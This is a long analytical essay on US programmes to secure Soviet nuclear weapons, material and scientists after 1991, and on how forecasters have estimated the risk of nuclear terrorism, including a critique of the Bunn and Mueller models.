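Destroying weapons also has a more lasting effect than securing nuclear material. Once a crew has cut up a bomber, Russia would have to build another to replace it. A plant with good alarms must still maintain them, train new guards and count its material every year for as long as it has any. The number of launchers destroyed is therefore a good measure of progress, but the number of buildings secured is a poor guide to how well guarded they are ten years later.

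### From stronger doors to proper inventories

The Department of Energy ran most of the work on material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A). Kenneth Fairfax, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow from 1993 to 1995, helped get this work under way by sending cables about "holes in the fence" at Russian nuclear sites.

American teams usually upgraded a site in two stages. They began with cheap, quick fixes to slow an intruder down, such as hardened doors and windows, new locks, fences and movable barriers at the entrances. The full upgrade came later and, depending on the site, might include sensors, a central alarm station, electronic passes and guards stationed closer to the material. The teams also supplied seals that show if someone has opened a container, instruments to measure the material, and databases to record its location.

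The quick fixes would have helped against the break-in at the Andreeva Guba naval base, but not against Leonid Smirnov, whose job was to handle the uranium he stole. Catching a thief like him requires accurate measurement of the material. The second stage was slower and more intrusive, but it was more important because insiders took part in every documented theft.

Moving material into fewer buildings helps against both kinds of thief. At Luch, the plant where Smirnov had worked, the teams helped to consolidate HEU from 50 areas in 17 buildings to five areas in four buildings, according to NNSA (2007), the branch of the Department of Energy that by then ran the programme. A shipbuilding institute in St Petersburg sent all its HEU to a more secure site.

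The Russian navy cooperated more readily than most. The Department of Energy finished upgrading the navy's 11 fuel stores by the end of 2004 and its 39 warhead sites by 2009. Teams also finished upgrading 25 sites belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles, in October 2007, nearly two years early.

### Project Sapphire

Removing material is more reliable than guarding it, if the owner agrees. After independence, Kazakhstan found about 600 kilograms of HEU at a metals plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, left over from a Soviet project to make submarine fuel. Most of it was about 90% enriched. The plant had poor security. Kazakhstan had no use for the uranium and told the United States about it.

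In the autumn of 1994, about 30 American specialists spent roughly six weeks at the plant, measuring the uranium and repacking it for transport. Military cargo planes then flew it to the United States, where it went to the nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The American and Kazakh governments announced the operation, called Project Sapphire, only after the uranium had left Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan received money and aid in return for the uranium.

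The Project Sapphire shipment contained more than 20 significant quantities. It had roughly fifty times as much uranium-235 as all the thefts that Potter and Sokova listed for 1991 to 2001 combined. Nobody is known to have stolen any of the material before the project secured it, but it could have leaked on a far larger scale than those thefts.

The method worked because Kazakhstan did not want to be a nuclear state. Russia would never have let the Americans fly its weapons uranium to Tennessee. Russia did later take back HEU that the Soviet Union had supplied to research reactors abroad. In one night operation, a plane carried 14 kilograms of this uranium from a technical university in Prague to Russia.

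### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

The United States reduced Russia's own stock of HEU by buying some of it. Under a 1993 agreement known as Megatons to Megawatts, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled warheads to the low enrichment that power reactors use. The United States Enrichment Corporation bought the diluted uranium and sold it to electricity companies.

Dilution is simple compared with enrichment. Mixing one tonne of 90% enriched uranium with natural or slightly enriched uranium produces at least 20 tonnes of fuel at 4.5%. Reversing the process requires an enrichment plant, which thieves and terrorists do not have. Using the fuel in a reactor consumes most of its uranium-235.

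Russia diluted about 30 tonnes of highly enriched uranium a year and passed the halfway mark in 2005. Experts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, wanted Russia and the United States to double the pace, since the remaining uranium could still be used in weapons until it was diluted. The two governments did not do so, and the last shipment left Russia on schedule in 2013. For much of that time, about a tenth of American electricity was generated with fuel made from former Soviet warheads.

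By quantity this was the most successful part of the whole effort. The 500 tonnes amounted to some 18,000 significant quantities. Russia still has about 680 tonnes of HEU, so without the purchase its stock might be more than 70% larger. The scheme also largely paid for itself, because the electricity companies needed fuel and Russia needed the income. (No government could buy a stolen AI model out of existence in this way, since the seller could keep a copy.)

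Diluting 500 tonnes of Russia's highly enriched uranium (HEU) reduced the risk of theft less than you might expect from the amount. The uranium came from warheads, which Russia guarded best, while the known thieves stole from fuel plants, institutes and naval stores. Dismantling the warheads and diluting the uranium also meant moving a lot of HEU between sites. Even without those 500 tonnes, Russia still had plenty of HEU that could be stolen.

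### Weapons scientists and the states that wanted them

Physicists can't be locked up the way uranium can. Between 1991 and 1994, Russian state funding for science fell by 75%. *From Crisis to Transition*, a study of Russian nuclear physicists, reports that the staff of Vladimir Nechai, the laboratory director who killed himself in 1996, were "close to starvation".

Foreign governments tried to recruit such people. In late 1992 Russian security officers stopped several dozen missile specialists and their relatives at a Moscow airport, on their way to North Korea. The best-known nuclear case concerns Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at one of the two main Soviet weapons institutes and spent several years in Iran from the mid-1990s. Western analysts identified him as the foreign expert who, according to the IAEA, had helped Iran with explosives research relevant to a bomb.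 The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that he denied helping Iran's nuclear programme and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. His explanation is possible, because his specialty, using explosions to make tiny diamonds, has commercial uses. But the same skill is useful for designing the explosive part of a bomb.

Cases like these are rare in the public record. Glenn Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. He had been the first director of the main programme for employing these experts, so he had good sources but also an interest in its success. A scientist who gives advice by email or on holiday may never be noticed.

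### The International Science and Technology Center

That programme was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up in Moscow. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and from 1994 the centre awarded grants that paid for their time on the projects it chose. It eventually worked with thousands of scientists at more than 700 institutes in Russia and six other former Soviet republics, according to The Scientist's *From Russia, with Labs*.

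The centre paid the researchers directly and let their institutes keep only 10% for overheads. This mattered because institute directors were short of money. At the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St Petersburg, research and equipment fell from 40 to 50% of spending in 1991 to 5 to 7% in 1995, as wages and utility bills took up almost all the rest. By then international programmes, including the ISTC, supplied 30% of the institute's income.

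The grants were usually part-time, so a scientist could spend the rest of the week designing weapons for Russia. American newspapers complained that the centre was paying for Russian military research. A National Academies committee found no evidence of this, and the centre's officials replied that they had never meant to stop all weapons work, only to reduce the risk that people would sell their skills abroad. That answer is reasonable, but a laboratory still benefits if it can keep its designers on a small salary because foreigners pay the rest. Russian critics complained instead that the centre let foreigners steal the country's best ideas and people.

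Other American programmes tried to create permanent jobs, especially in the closed cities. By 2007 NNSA said it had "engaged" more than 16,000 weapons scientists and engineers but had helped create only about 5,000 lasting civilian jobs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) reports that more than 22,000 scientists received civilian employment. These totals do not measure how many scientists would have considered selling their knowledge, or how many returned to weapons work when a grant ended.

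### Asking scientists whether they would go

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes to find out whether the grants worked. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises Ball's December 2004 talk on the results.

Of those surveyed, 21% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not. Older scientists, women and people who lived near Moscow were less willing to go, while experience of weapons research made no difference. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

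The difference is large, but the grants may not have caused it. Half the sample had received a grant, and these recipients were probably more successful and better connected, with more to keep them in Russia anyway. They may also have given the answers they thought the survey's Western funders wanted. Comparing them with the 12% of the sample who had applied for grants and failed would have been more informative, since both groups wanted Western money. Ball's summary instead groups the failed applicants with those who never applied. The percentages are also slightly inconsistent. If the share was 12% in one half of the sample and 25% in the other, the overall figure should be 18 or 19%, so the published percentages probably come from somewhat different groups or weightings.

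A more serious limitation is that the Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the nuclear weapons complex, refused to let the researchers into its institutes. They surveyed people whose fields could be relevant to weapons, but missed most of those who knew how to make a nuclear bomb. The abstract of *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) nonetheless describes the respondents as scientists with knowledge of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The State Department, which helped fund the ISTC, also paid for the survey as an evaluation of its own programmes.

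Telling a survey that you would work in North Korea is also much easier than moving there. A buyer has to find the right specialist and offer enough money without attracting the security services, and the specialist then has to be useful in a foreign laboratory. A RAND briefing by Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) therefore examined the people and states seeking expertise as well as the scientists who might supply it. The grants mostly reached researchers, though a country trying to build a bomb may need a good machinist just as much.

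### What the work cost

The table shows what Congress provided for the main parts of the work in Russia and its neighbours. It combines figures from the Congressional Research Service with a total for material security from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020). It leaves out funding for the scientists and the HEU purchase, which was mostly a commercial sale.

| Work | Budget years | $ million |
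|---|---|---|
| Eliminating launchers and missiles | 1993–2015 | 2,436 |
| Transporting warheads | 1992–2011 | 409 |
| Securing warhead stores (Defense Department) | 1995–2011 | about 840 |
| Securing Russian navy sites (Department of Energy) | 2002–2012 | 368 |
| Securing Strategic Rocket Forces sites (Department of Energy) | 2002–2012 | 675 |
| Containers and the Mayak store | 1992–2001 | 484 |
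| Securing fissile material at other Russian sites | 1993–2014 | more than 1,000 |

These items come to a little over $6 billion. Eliminating missiles and launchers took $2.4 billion, about two-fifths of the total. This work accounted for more than half of the Defense Department's programme in the early years. About $1.5 billion went to the material that thieves could carry out, which looks like the wrong balance if the aim was to prevent leaks. But the missiles were aimed at the United States, and destroying them was easier to verify and to explain to voters.

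### Locked doors and optimistic counts

Disputes over access delayed American work to secure Russia's warhead stores. American law required officials to check that recipients were using American equipment properly, but Russia wanted to keep its weapons complex secret. For years it would not even say how many stores needed work. An agreement in February 2003 gave the Americans limited access to the stores, and Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed in 2005 to speed up the work. The two American departments responsible finished the upgrades by the end of 2008.

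Russia kept the Americans out of some of the most important material sites. In 2001 GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported that the Department of Energy was improving security for 192 tonnes of weapons-usable material, but that Russian secrecy was holding up work on several hundred tonnes more. In 2007 Russia was still denying access to two sites with many buildings and vast amounts of material. Russia never let the programme into major facilities in three of the closed cities that had produced material for weapons.

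The official count of secured buildings also overstated progress. GAO pointed out in 2007 that the Department of Energy called a building "secured" once it had received only limited upgrades, even if it was still waiting for the full set. The 160 secured buildings that NNSA announced that August therefore included some that had better doors and locks but lacked other upgrades the teams thought they needed.

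Upkeep was another weakness. American teams rated 25 Russian sites on whether each could maintain its own system, in areas such as training, repairs, testing and budgeting. Between GAO's 2010 audit and the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low ones fell by about half, but low scores remained at many sites. The teams still worried about slow guard forces, too little testing and a lack of money. Some cameras and monitors from the early years were already obsolete.

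### How the work in Russia ended

By 2012 Russia could afford its own nuclear security and disliked being treated as a charity case. Its officials complained that Americans inspected Russian sites while Russians got no similar access in the United States, and some American analysts thought the complaint was fair. In October Russia said it would not renew the umbrella agreement on the old terms, and the agreement expired in June 2013.

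A replacement, signed three days earlier, let the Department of Energy continue its work on material but excluded the Russian Defence Ministry, so American help with warheads and missiles stopped. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and the United States imposed sanctions. That December Russia ended nearly all the remaining cooperation, three years before the Americans had planned to finish handing over responsibility.

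Several jobs were left unfinished. At one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors, and the American team never learned whether Russia completed them. At another, Russia pulled out before signing contracts to move the guards closer to the material ($1 million) and update alarm software ($300,000). Both sums were trivial for either government, so the work hardly stopped for lack of money.

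Congress made work in Russia harder to resume. From the 2015 budget onwards it barred NNSA from funding most new work there unless the energy secretary granted a waiver, and no secretary had done so by 2020. Since 2017 the law has allowed a waiver only for an urgent nuclear threat in Russia.

### How much credit the programme deserves

Nobody has confirmed a leak of nuclear material from Russia large enough to make a bomb. The National Academies credit the programme with "an important contribution" to reducing the risk of nuclear terrorism. That seems right, but it is hard to say how important the contribution was, because in the same years Russia's economy also grew rapidly (after 1999), nuclear workers got their wages on time, and the security services tightened their hold on the closed cities.

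The fall in known thefts is poor evidence for either explanation, because it came too early. Police recovered the last kilogram quantities in 1994 and 1995. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996) reported that the American work on material security had started slowly and was only then gaining momentum, so it had not yet changed much at most sites. Russia's economic recovery came later, after the financial crash of 1998. Perhaps would-be thieves had learned that the buyers were policemen, or perhaps later thieves were better at hiding. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Smuggling and International Terrorism* found little visible evidence that terrorists or hostile states were buying stolen material at all. If there were few such buyers, the demand the programme guarded against was smaller than people feared.

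Timing also counts against the programme. Russia needed help most in the 1990s, when it could not pay its guards. Yet GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) still described "limited progress" in protecting the roughly 650 tonnes of weapons-usable material in the former Soviet states. The work went fastest between 2005 and 2008, when high oil prices meant Russia could have paid for the security work itself. It might not have chosen to, though, and American money and attention probably made the work a higher priority.

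The case for crediting the United States is strongest where it did something nobody else was likely to do. Kazakhstan had no good alternative to Project Sapphire. Russia would have had little reason to dilute 500 tonnes of HEU without a buyer. American money and diplomacy also helped persuade three new states to give up nuclear weapons, although they had other reasons, including the cost of keeping weapons they did not fully control.

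The programme deserves less credit for eliminating missiles, because many were old and Russia had agreed by treaty to reduce their number. The grants to scientists are the hardest part to judge. They may have kept a few people with dangerous knowledge from going abroad, which would justify the expense, but the survey cannot show whether they did.

American teams also brought modern methods of measuring and tracking material. Russian officials might not have adopted these on their own, since Soviet security had relied on guards and the police. The six independent experts GAO interviewed for its 2020 audit thought Russian sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders, but doubted that the sites were doing enough about insiders. This was informed opinion, because the experts no longer had access to the sites and Russia refused to let GAO interview its officials. Their view does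 fit how Russian managers behaved before the Americans came.

### What remains in 2025 and 2026

The programme still exists, mostly outside Russia. By 2022 it was working in more than 30 countries on problems such as border security and the safety of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Biological work already made up nearly 60% of the Defense Department's 2016 budget request for the programme. The ISTC moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan after Russia withdrew from it.

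Ukraine and Kazakhstan remain free of nuclear weapons. Russia said in 2023 that it had started moving some short-range nuclear weapons back to Belarus, under its own control. In 2016 Russia suspended its part in an agreement that required it and the United States each to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, and in October 2025 it formally left. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. American inspectors had last visited Russian missile bases under the treaty in 2020.

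No one can reverse the sale of the 500 tonnes of HEU, and American reactors used most of it long ago. Russia still holds the rest of its HEU at more than two dozen sites. Alarms and cameras from the first American projects would now be about thirty years old, and American specialists have no regular way to find out whether Russia has replaced them.

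## Who has sought a terrorist bomb and how likely one is

The people who carried uranium out of Russian plants in the 1990s seldom had a buyer. A few terrorist groups were looking for a seller in the same years, but as far as anyone knows, they never met the smugglers. No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb, so forecasters have no past attacks on which to base their estimates, and they disagree widely. Some have put the chance of an attack within ten years above one-half, while others have put the chance that any single attempt would succeed at one in several billion.

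These forecasts mostly concern a nuclear explosion. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, is easier to make and would kill far fewer people.

### The groups that tried

Only a handful of groups are known to have made a sustained effort to get a nuclear bomb. *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, by Bunn, Kuznetsov and colleagues, names al-Qaeda, militant groups in Russia's North Caucasus, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Four of the eight people who wrote it were retired Russian officers, so it isn't simply an American view.

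Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a large following in Russia, where it looked into buying a nuclear weapon. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, hoping to mine uranium. Even with a rich mine, the cult would still have had to enrich the uranium, which took Pakistan nine years. It obtained neither a bomb nor fissile material. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people.

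Al-Qaeda tried for longer. *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2008), testimony to a US Senate committee, reports that Osama bin Laden called acquiring nuclear weapons a "religious duty" and that his operatives repeatedly tried to buy nuclear material and recruit experts. A former member, Jamal al-Fadl, testified in New York in 2001 about an attempt to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million. Nobody has shown that the uranium was of any use. In August 2001 two Pakistani nuclear scientists met bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, and discussed nuclear weapons. *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn and Wier, 2005) reports that in 2003 bin Laden obtained a ruling from a radical Saudi cleric that permitted a nuclear attack on American civilians, and required one if nothing else would stop American actions against Muslims.

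None of this brought al-Qaeda close to a bomb. Bunn told the senators that he knew of no convincing evidence that any terrorist group had acquired a weapon or the material for one, or that al-Qaeda had assembled the expertise to build one. Some of its senior people seemed confused about nuclear matters. American intelligence agencies had judged that al-Qaeda could make a crude device if it got fissile material, but it was doubtful that it would get any. The group also lost its Afghan sanctuary at the end of 2001.

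The evidence on the North Caucasus groups is weaker. In 2001 terrorist teams scouted Russian warhead stores, which falls far short of robbing one. A trial in 2003 revealed that a Russian businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client, and had contacted residents of Sarov, the closed city formerly called Arzamas-16. The client may have had terrorist links. The people he dealt with seem to have had no plutonium, since a news report on the case called them con artists.

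Daly, Parachini and Rosenau found in *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* that even sophisticated terrorists had fallen for scams, and that neither large resources nor a state's protection guaranteed success. They also concluded that Russian officials had been less corrupt, and Russian material more secure, than many Western analysts alleged. That is hard to reconcile with how easy the known thefts were. Perhaps the thieves, such as the engineer who wanted a refrigerator, had no contacts in groups like al-Qaeda.

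### Theft, purchase or a gift

No terrorist group can produce its own fissile material, so it has to get the material or a finished weapon from a state's stock. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, divides the possibilities into four: outsiders can steal it, insiders can steal it for the group, someone who has already stolen it can sell it, or a government can hand it over.

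When he wrote, there was no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site or transport clearly in order to steal a weapon or material. He found this puzzling, because some research reactors with HEU were protected only by a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Terrorists may not have known which sites had the material. They may also have expected a raid to start a manhunt that would leave them no time to use what they took. In 1977 terrorists attacked an American nuclear weapons base in West Germany. Some writers think they were after the weapons, but the base commander thought they would have brought a bigger force for that.

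In a more worrying raid, on 8 November 2007, two armed teams attacked South Africa's Pelindaba nuclear site, which stored hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade HEU. Guards chased one team away. The other disabled the perimeter detection system, shot a worker in the emergency control centre, spent 45 minutes inside without meeting any guards, and left through the hole it had cut in the fence. The police arrested three men and soon released them. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the raiders wanted the uranium, but they showed that a small armed group could get into and out of such a site.

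Insiders have a much longer record of success, as the Russian thefts show, but no known insider was working for terrorists. The remaining route is the black market, which both Aum and al-Qaeda tried. Buyers and sellers there have to worry that the other side is a swindler, a killer or a policeman. Bunn wanted police forces to run more fake sales and purchases to increase that fear. The political scientist John Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, is less sure that these operations are necessary, because all the uranium police have recovered from sellers would not have been enough for one bomb.

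### Whether a state would give a bomb away

After September 2001, American leaders worried that a state might give terrorists a nuclear weapon. President George W. Bush said that rogue states were the most likely source of such weapons, and this fear helped him justify the invasion of Iraq. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that the fear makes little sense. They reason that a leader who did not care about retaliation could simply order the attack himself, while one who did would use terrorists only if he expected to stay anonymous. Their argument therefore depends on how often attackers stay anonymous.

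There are no cases of nuclear terrorism to study, so *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a summary of an article by the same writers, uses data on ordinary terrorism. Investigators had identified the group responsible for about 40% of attacks that killed fewer than five people and 73% of attacks that killed more than a hundred. For attacks that killed ten or more on the territory of the United States or a major ally, they had identified the group in 36 of 37 cases (97%).

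Investigators would then have to trace the group to its sponsor. A government would trust only a group it had worked with for years with something this dangerous, and most such groups have one or two sponsors. By Lieber and Press's count, Pakistan was the only country in 2013 that both sponsored terrorists and had enough material for a weapon. They also think officials worry too much about gaps in nuclear forensics, the matching of debris to known stocks. In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they point out that governments have usually found the culprits through intercepted calls, informants, allies' tips and coercion.

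Thirty-seven cases are a small sample, and a true rate as low as 86% would be compatible with them. But it is hard to imagine a leader staking his country on a one-in-seven chance of escaping notice. The list of suspects has grown since 2013, because Iran, which sponsors Hezbollah, has made a large stock of HEU, but there are still only two suspects on it.

A reader of their summary raised a better objection, that a government might sponsor an attack and blame a rogue officer. Pakistan's security services act partly on their own, and the United States did not punish Pakistan severely after finding bin Laden there. Press replied that an adviser who proposed this plan to Iran's supreme leader would be hanged. He is probably right about an attack that destroyed a city. But when Pakistan's government blamed one man, A.Q. Khan, for nuclear sales to three countries and then pardoned him, it suffered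 very little, though in that case nobody had died.

Khan also poses a problem for the argument because he shows that the seller could be an individual. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, was persuaded by Lieber and Press but noted that they assume the source would be a state. The threat of retaliation deters a president more than it deters an engineer selling for personal profit. Levi, in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, separates transfers that leaders authorise from failures of their security. In *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agreed that an authorised gift was unlikely, but thought this was fairly obvious and that theft was the more serious danger.

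Deterrence also weakens if a government expects to fall anyway. Before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies agreed that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States unless a war threatened to destroy his regime or he wanted revenge for one. If that was right, invading Iraq to prevent him from giving weapons to terrorists made him more likely to do so while the invasion lasted.

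States have given nuclear help to other states, and China's reported gift of highly enriched uranium to Pakistan is the best example. But Pakistan wanted a bomb to deter India, and China could expect it to keep the bomb at home.

### How Bunn got 29% a decade

Bunn's model combines these routes into a single estimate. He assumed that two groups had both the interest and the ability to have some chance of success, and that each had a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. He then guessed how often a group would choose each route and how often that route would work.

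| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift from a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

So one attempt in five obtains a weapon or the material for one. The group then has a 40% chance of turning what it has into a working bomb, and a 70% chance of delivering it and setting it off. The rest is arithmetic:

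- chance that one attempt ends in an explosion: 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, or 5.6%
- chance of an explosion in a year: 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034, or 3.4%
- chance in ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29, or 29%

(In the published article, the first of these lines misprints the figure for the gift as 0.5 instead of 0.05, but the answer is correct.) He put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, which makes the expected loss about $1.17 trillion a decade.

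Bunn called his values "one plausible estimate" and invited readers to substitute their own. The next table shows the results for different values. The 14% and 8% are his results, and the others follow from his formula.

| Change to his values | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| No state ever helps | 28% |
| Each group makes an attempt in 10 to 20% of years | 11 to 21% |
| A fifth fewer groups, and the rest 40% less likely to succeed | 15% |
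| Much better security at nuclear sites | 14% |
| Chances of getting the material and of making a bomb both halved | 8% |
| Chance of making a bomb cut from 40% to 4% | 3.3% |

Even if Lieber and Press are entirely right, Bunn's 29% total would hardly change, because he already thought a gift from a state was unlikely. The rate of attempts matters more. He knew of three to six serious attempts in the previous fifteen years, or 10 to 20% per group per year. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts, so a good part of the 29% comes from plots for which there is no evidence.

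For the case with fewer and weaker groups, he printed 9.4% because he accidentally started from 3.4% instead of 5.6%. The corrected figure is 15%, so in his example better counterterrorism halves the risk instead of cutting it to a third.

The last row has the largest effect because every route depends on making a working bomb. If that factor is ten times too high, the whole estimate is almost ten times too high. Nobody has good evidence on whether the factor should be 40% or 4%. Mueller quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, otherwise one of the most worried forecasters, as writing that the job could be done but "not on a tight schedule and not with high confidence".

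### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller thinks the danger is tiny, and presented his calculation at a conference in 2008 before including it in the book. He lists twenty steps, all of which a group must complete to build a bomb from stolen HEU and explode it in another country. They include finding a badly guarded source, corrupting insiders who then stay loyal, crossing borders with the police in pursuit, recruiting specialists whose absence nobody reports, working for months without arousing suspicion, and getting the bomb to its target.

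He assumes the terrorists have an even chance of clearing each barrier, which he considers absurdly generous. Their chance of clearing all twenty is then one in 1,048,576. If the chance at each barrier is one in three, which he thinks slightly more realistic, the overall chance falls to one in 3,486,784,401.

He makes the same point without numbers by comparing a bomb plot with the September 2001 attacks. The hijackers needed a few pilots with basic training, some small blades and not much money, and they never had to trust a criminal or a stranger. A bomb plot would need many more people over months or years, and most of them would have to be highly skilled and completely loyal.

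The multiplication is less convincing than the list, because the answer depends on how finely he divides the task. He says he could have split some entries into two or three. If he had split one into three and kept the even chance for each, the odds would have become four times longer with no change in what the terrorists had to do. One-half is also not always a generous estimate, since there may be steps that a competent group would nearly always manage. If a group had an 87% chance at each of the twenty barriers, rather than 50%, it would succeed about 6% of the time, close to the 5.6% in Bunn's model.

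Multiplying the chances also assumes that the barriers are independent, so that a group that has passed ten of them is no more likely than any other group to pass the eleventh. Mueller tried to choose barriers of that kind and admits that he did not fully succeed. He argues that this hardly matters, because even if his estimate of one in 3.5 billion were too low by a factor of a thousand, the chance would still be only one in 3.5 million.

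A simple example suggests that the error could be much bigger than that. Suppose half of all groups are good, with a 90% chance of passing each barrier, and the other half are bad, with a 10% chance. The average chance at each barrier is still one-half, but a good group passes all twenty about 12% of the time. A group picked at random therefore succeeds about 6% of the time, some 60,000 times Mueller's figure. This example is extreme, but if only one group in a hundred were that good and the rest had a 50% chance at each barrier, a randomly picked group's chance of success would still be about one in 800.

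Several of his barriers do look related in this way. Loyal insiders, loyal smugglers and a team that doesn't talk all depend on a group's discipline, and a group with enough discipline for one probably has enough for the rest. He points out that dependence can also work against the terrorists, because a group that picks its specialists for loyalty may get less skilled ones.

He also considers repeated attempts. If terrorists had an even chance at each barrier, a hundred attempts would give them about a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding at least once, and a thousand attempts about one in 1,000. At Bunn's rate of six attempts a decade, the chance would be about one in 175,000 per decade. Repetition adds much more risk when each attempt has a moderate chance of success. Levi calculated that an 80% chance of passing each of ten barriers would leave about a 10% chance of passing them all. With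 six such attempts, the chance of at least one success would be almost half.

Levi added that a group facing even those odds might decide not to try. This may be why al-Qaeda put most of its effort into ordinary explosives. The number of attempts therefore depends on how hard it is to succeed, and a model that changes one while holding the other fixed will give misleading results.

### Forecasts and what happened

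Most forecasters relied on judgement instead of arithmetic. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism* that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade was "more likely than not". Mueller found that Allison had said something similar in 1995 about the years up to 2000, and that he repeated the 2004 forecast in 2006 without shortening the period. The words "on the current path" make the forecast hard to test, since Allison could always say that the path had changed, and Russian sites did become much more secure in those years.

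In 2004 and 2005 Senator Richard Lugar surveyed about 85 specialists on the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Their average estimate was 29.2%, the same as Bunn's result, which Bunn says was a coincidence. Most expected terrorists to be responsible. Johns Hopkins APL (2024) reports that 62% of the answers fell between 10% and 50%, so the specialists disagreed a good deal. Johns Hopkins APL says the question was about attacks on the United States, but Mueller says it covered the whole world. An average of 29% for the United States alone would be more alarming, because an attack on one country cannot be more likely than an attack anywhere in the world.

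Garwin went further in 2007, putting the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. Over ten years that comes to 89%, though the book gives 87%. In late 2008 a commission set up by Congress, with Allison among its nine members, said that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted urgently. This claim was weaker than it sounded, because "weapon of mass destruction" also covers chemical and biological weapons, and American law has applied the term even to hand grenades. The Harvard Gazette (2011) reported that the American and Russian specialists warned that year that the question could become "not if but when".

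No terrorist nuclear explosion has occurred since these forecasts were made. The table shows how likely that outcome was under each forecast, assuming the yearly risk stayed constant until late 2026.

| Forecast | Risk as stated | Chance of no attack by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Over 50% in ten years | Under 22% |
| Lugar's specialists, 2005 | 29% in ten years | 48% |
| Bunn, 2006 | 3.4% a year | 50% |
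| Garwin, 2007 | 20% a year | 1.4% |
| Mueller, at even chances and six attempts a decade | 1 in 175,000 in ten years | Almost 100% |

Garwin's estimate was almost certainly much too high, and Allison's looks doubtful. Bunn's is consistent with the record, since it implied a 50% chance of twenty years without a terrorist nuclear attack. Someone who in 2006 thought Bunn's estimate and Mueller's equally likely to be right should now give Bunn's about one chance in three.

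A stricter test of Bunn's values is whether terrorists have acquired any material. At 0.6 attempts a year and a one-in-five chance of success, groups should have obtained a weapon or enough material for one about 2.4 times since 2006. The chance of no successes in that time is about 7%. No success is publicly known, so he probably overestimated either the number of attempts or how often they succeed. But a group may have acquired some material, been unable to use it, and kept quiet.

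### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, doubt that anyone should be calculating these numbers. They note that the estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from more than one in two to one in three billion. That comparison mixes a ten-year forecast with the odds of a single attempt succeeding. If both are converted to yearly probabilities, assuming 0.6 attempts a year, they still differ by more than eight orders of magnitude.

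They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning one with so little relevant data that even experts cannot estimate its probability reliably. An insurer can use past accidents to estimate how likely young drivers are to crash. An engineer can measure how often a valve fails and combine that with the failure rates of a reactor's other parts. Terrorists, unlike valves, respond to what their opponents do. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but hostage-taking and assassination attempts increased. A model like Bunn's requires the chance that a group will choose the black market as an input, but that choice depends on how the group rates its other options, which is what an analyst would want to learn from the model.

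Downes and Hobbs recommend using the models to find out where people disagree. This is a sensible use of them, and Bunn intended his partly for that purpose. Some of the disagreements are about facts that somebody could check:

- Whether the sellers of small uranium samples had more to sell. Russia could compare its production records with its stocks.
- How many serious attempts there have been. Captured documents, trials and opened intelligence files would show whether the known cases are most of them.
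- How well nuclear sites resist an attack. Governments can stage mock raids and test whether insiders can get material past the guards.
- How easily a buyer finds a real seller. Police who run undercover operations already know how often the goods on offer are genuine.

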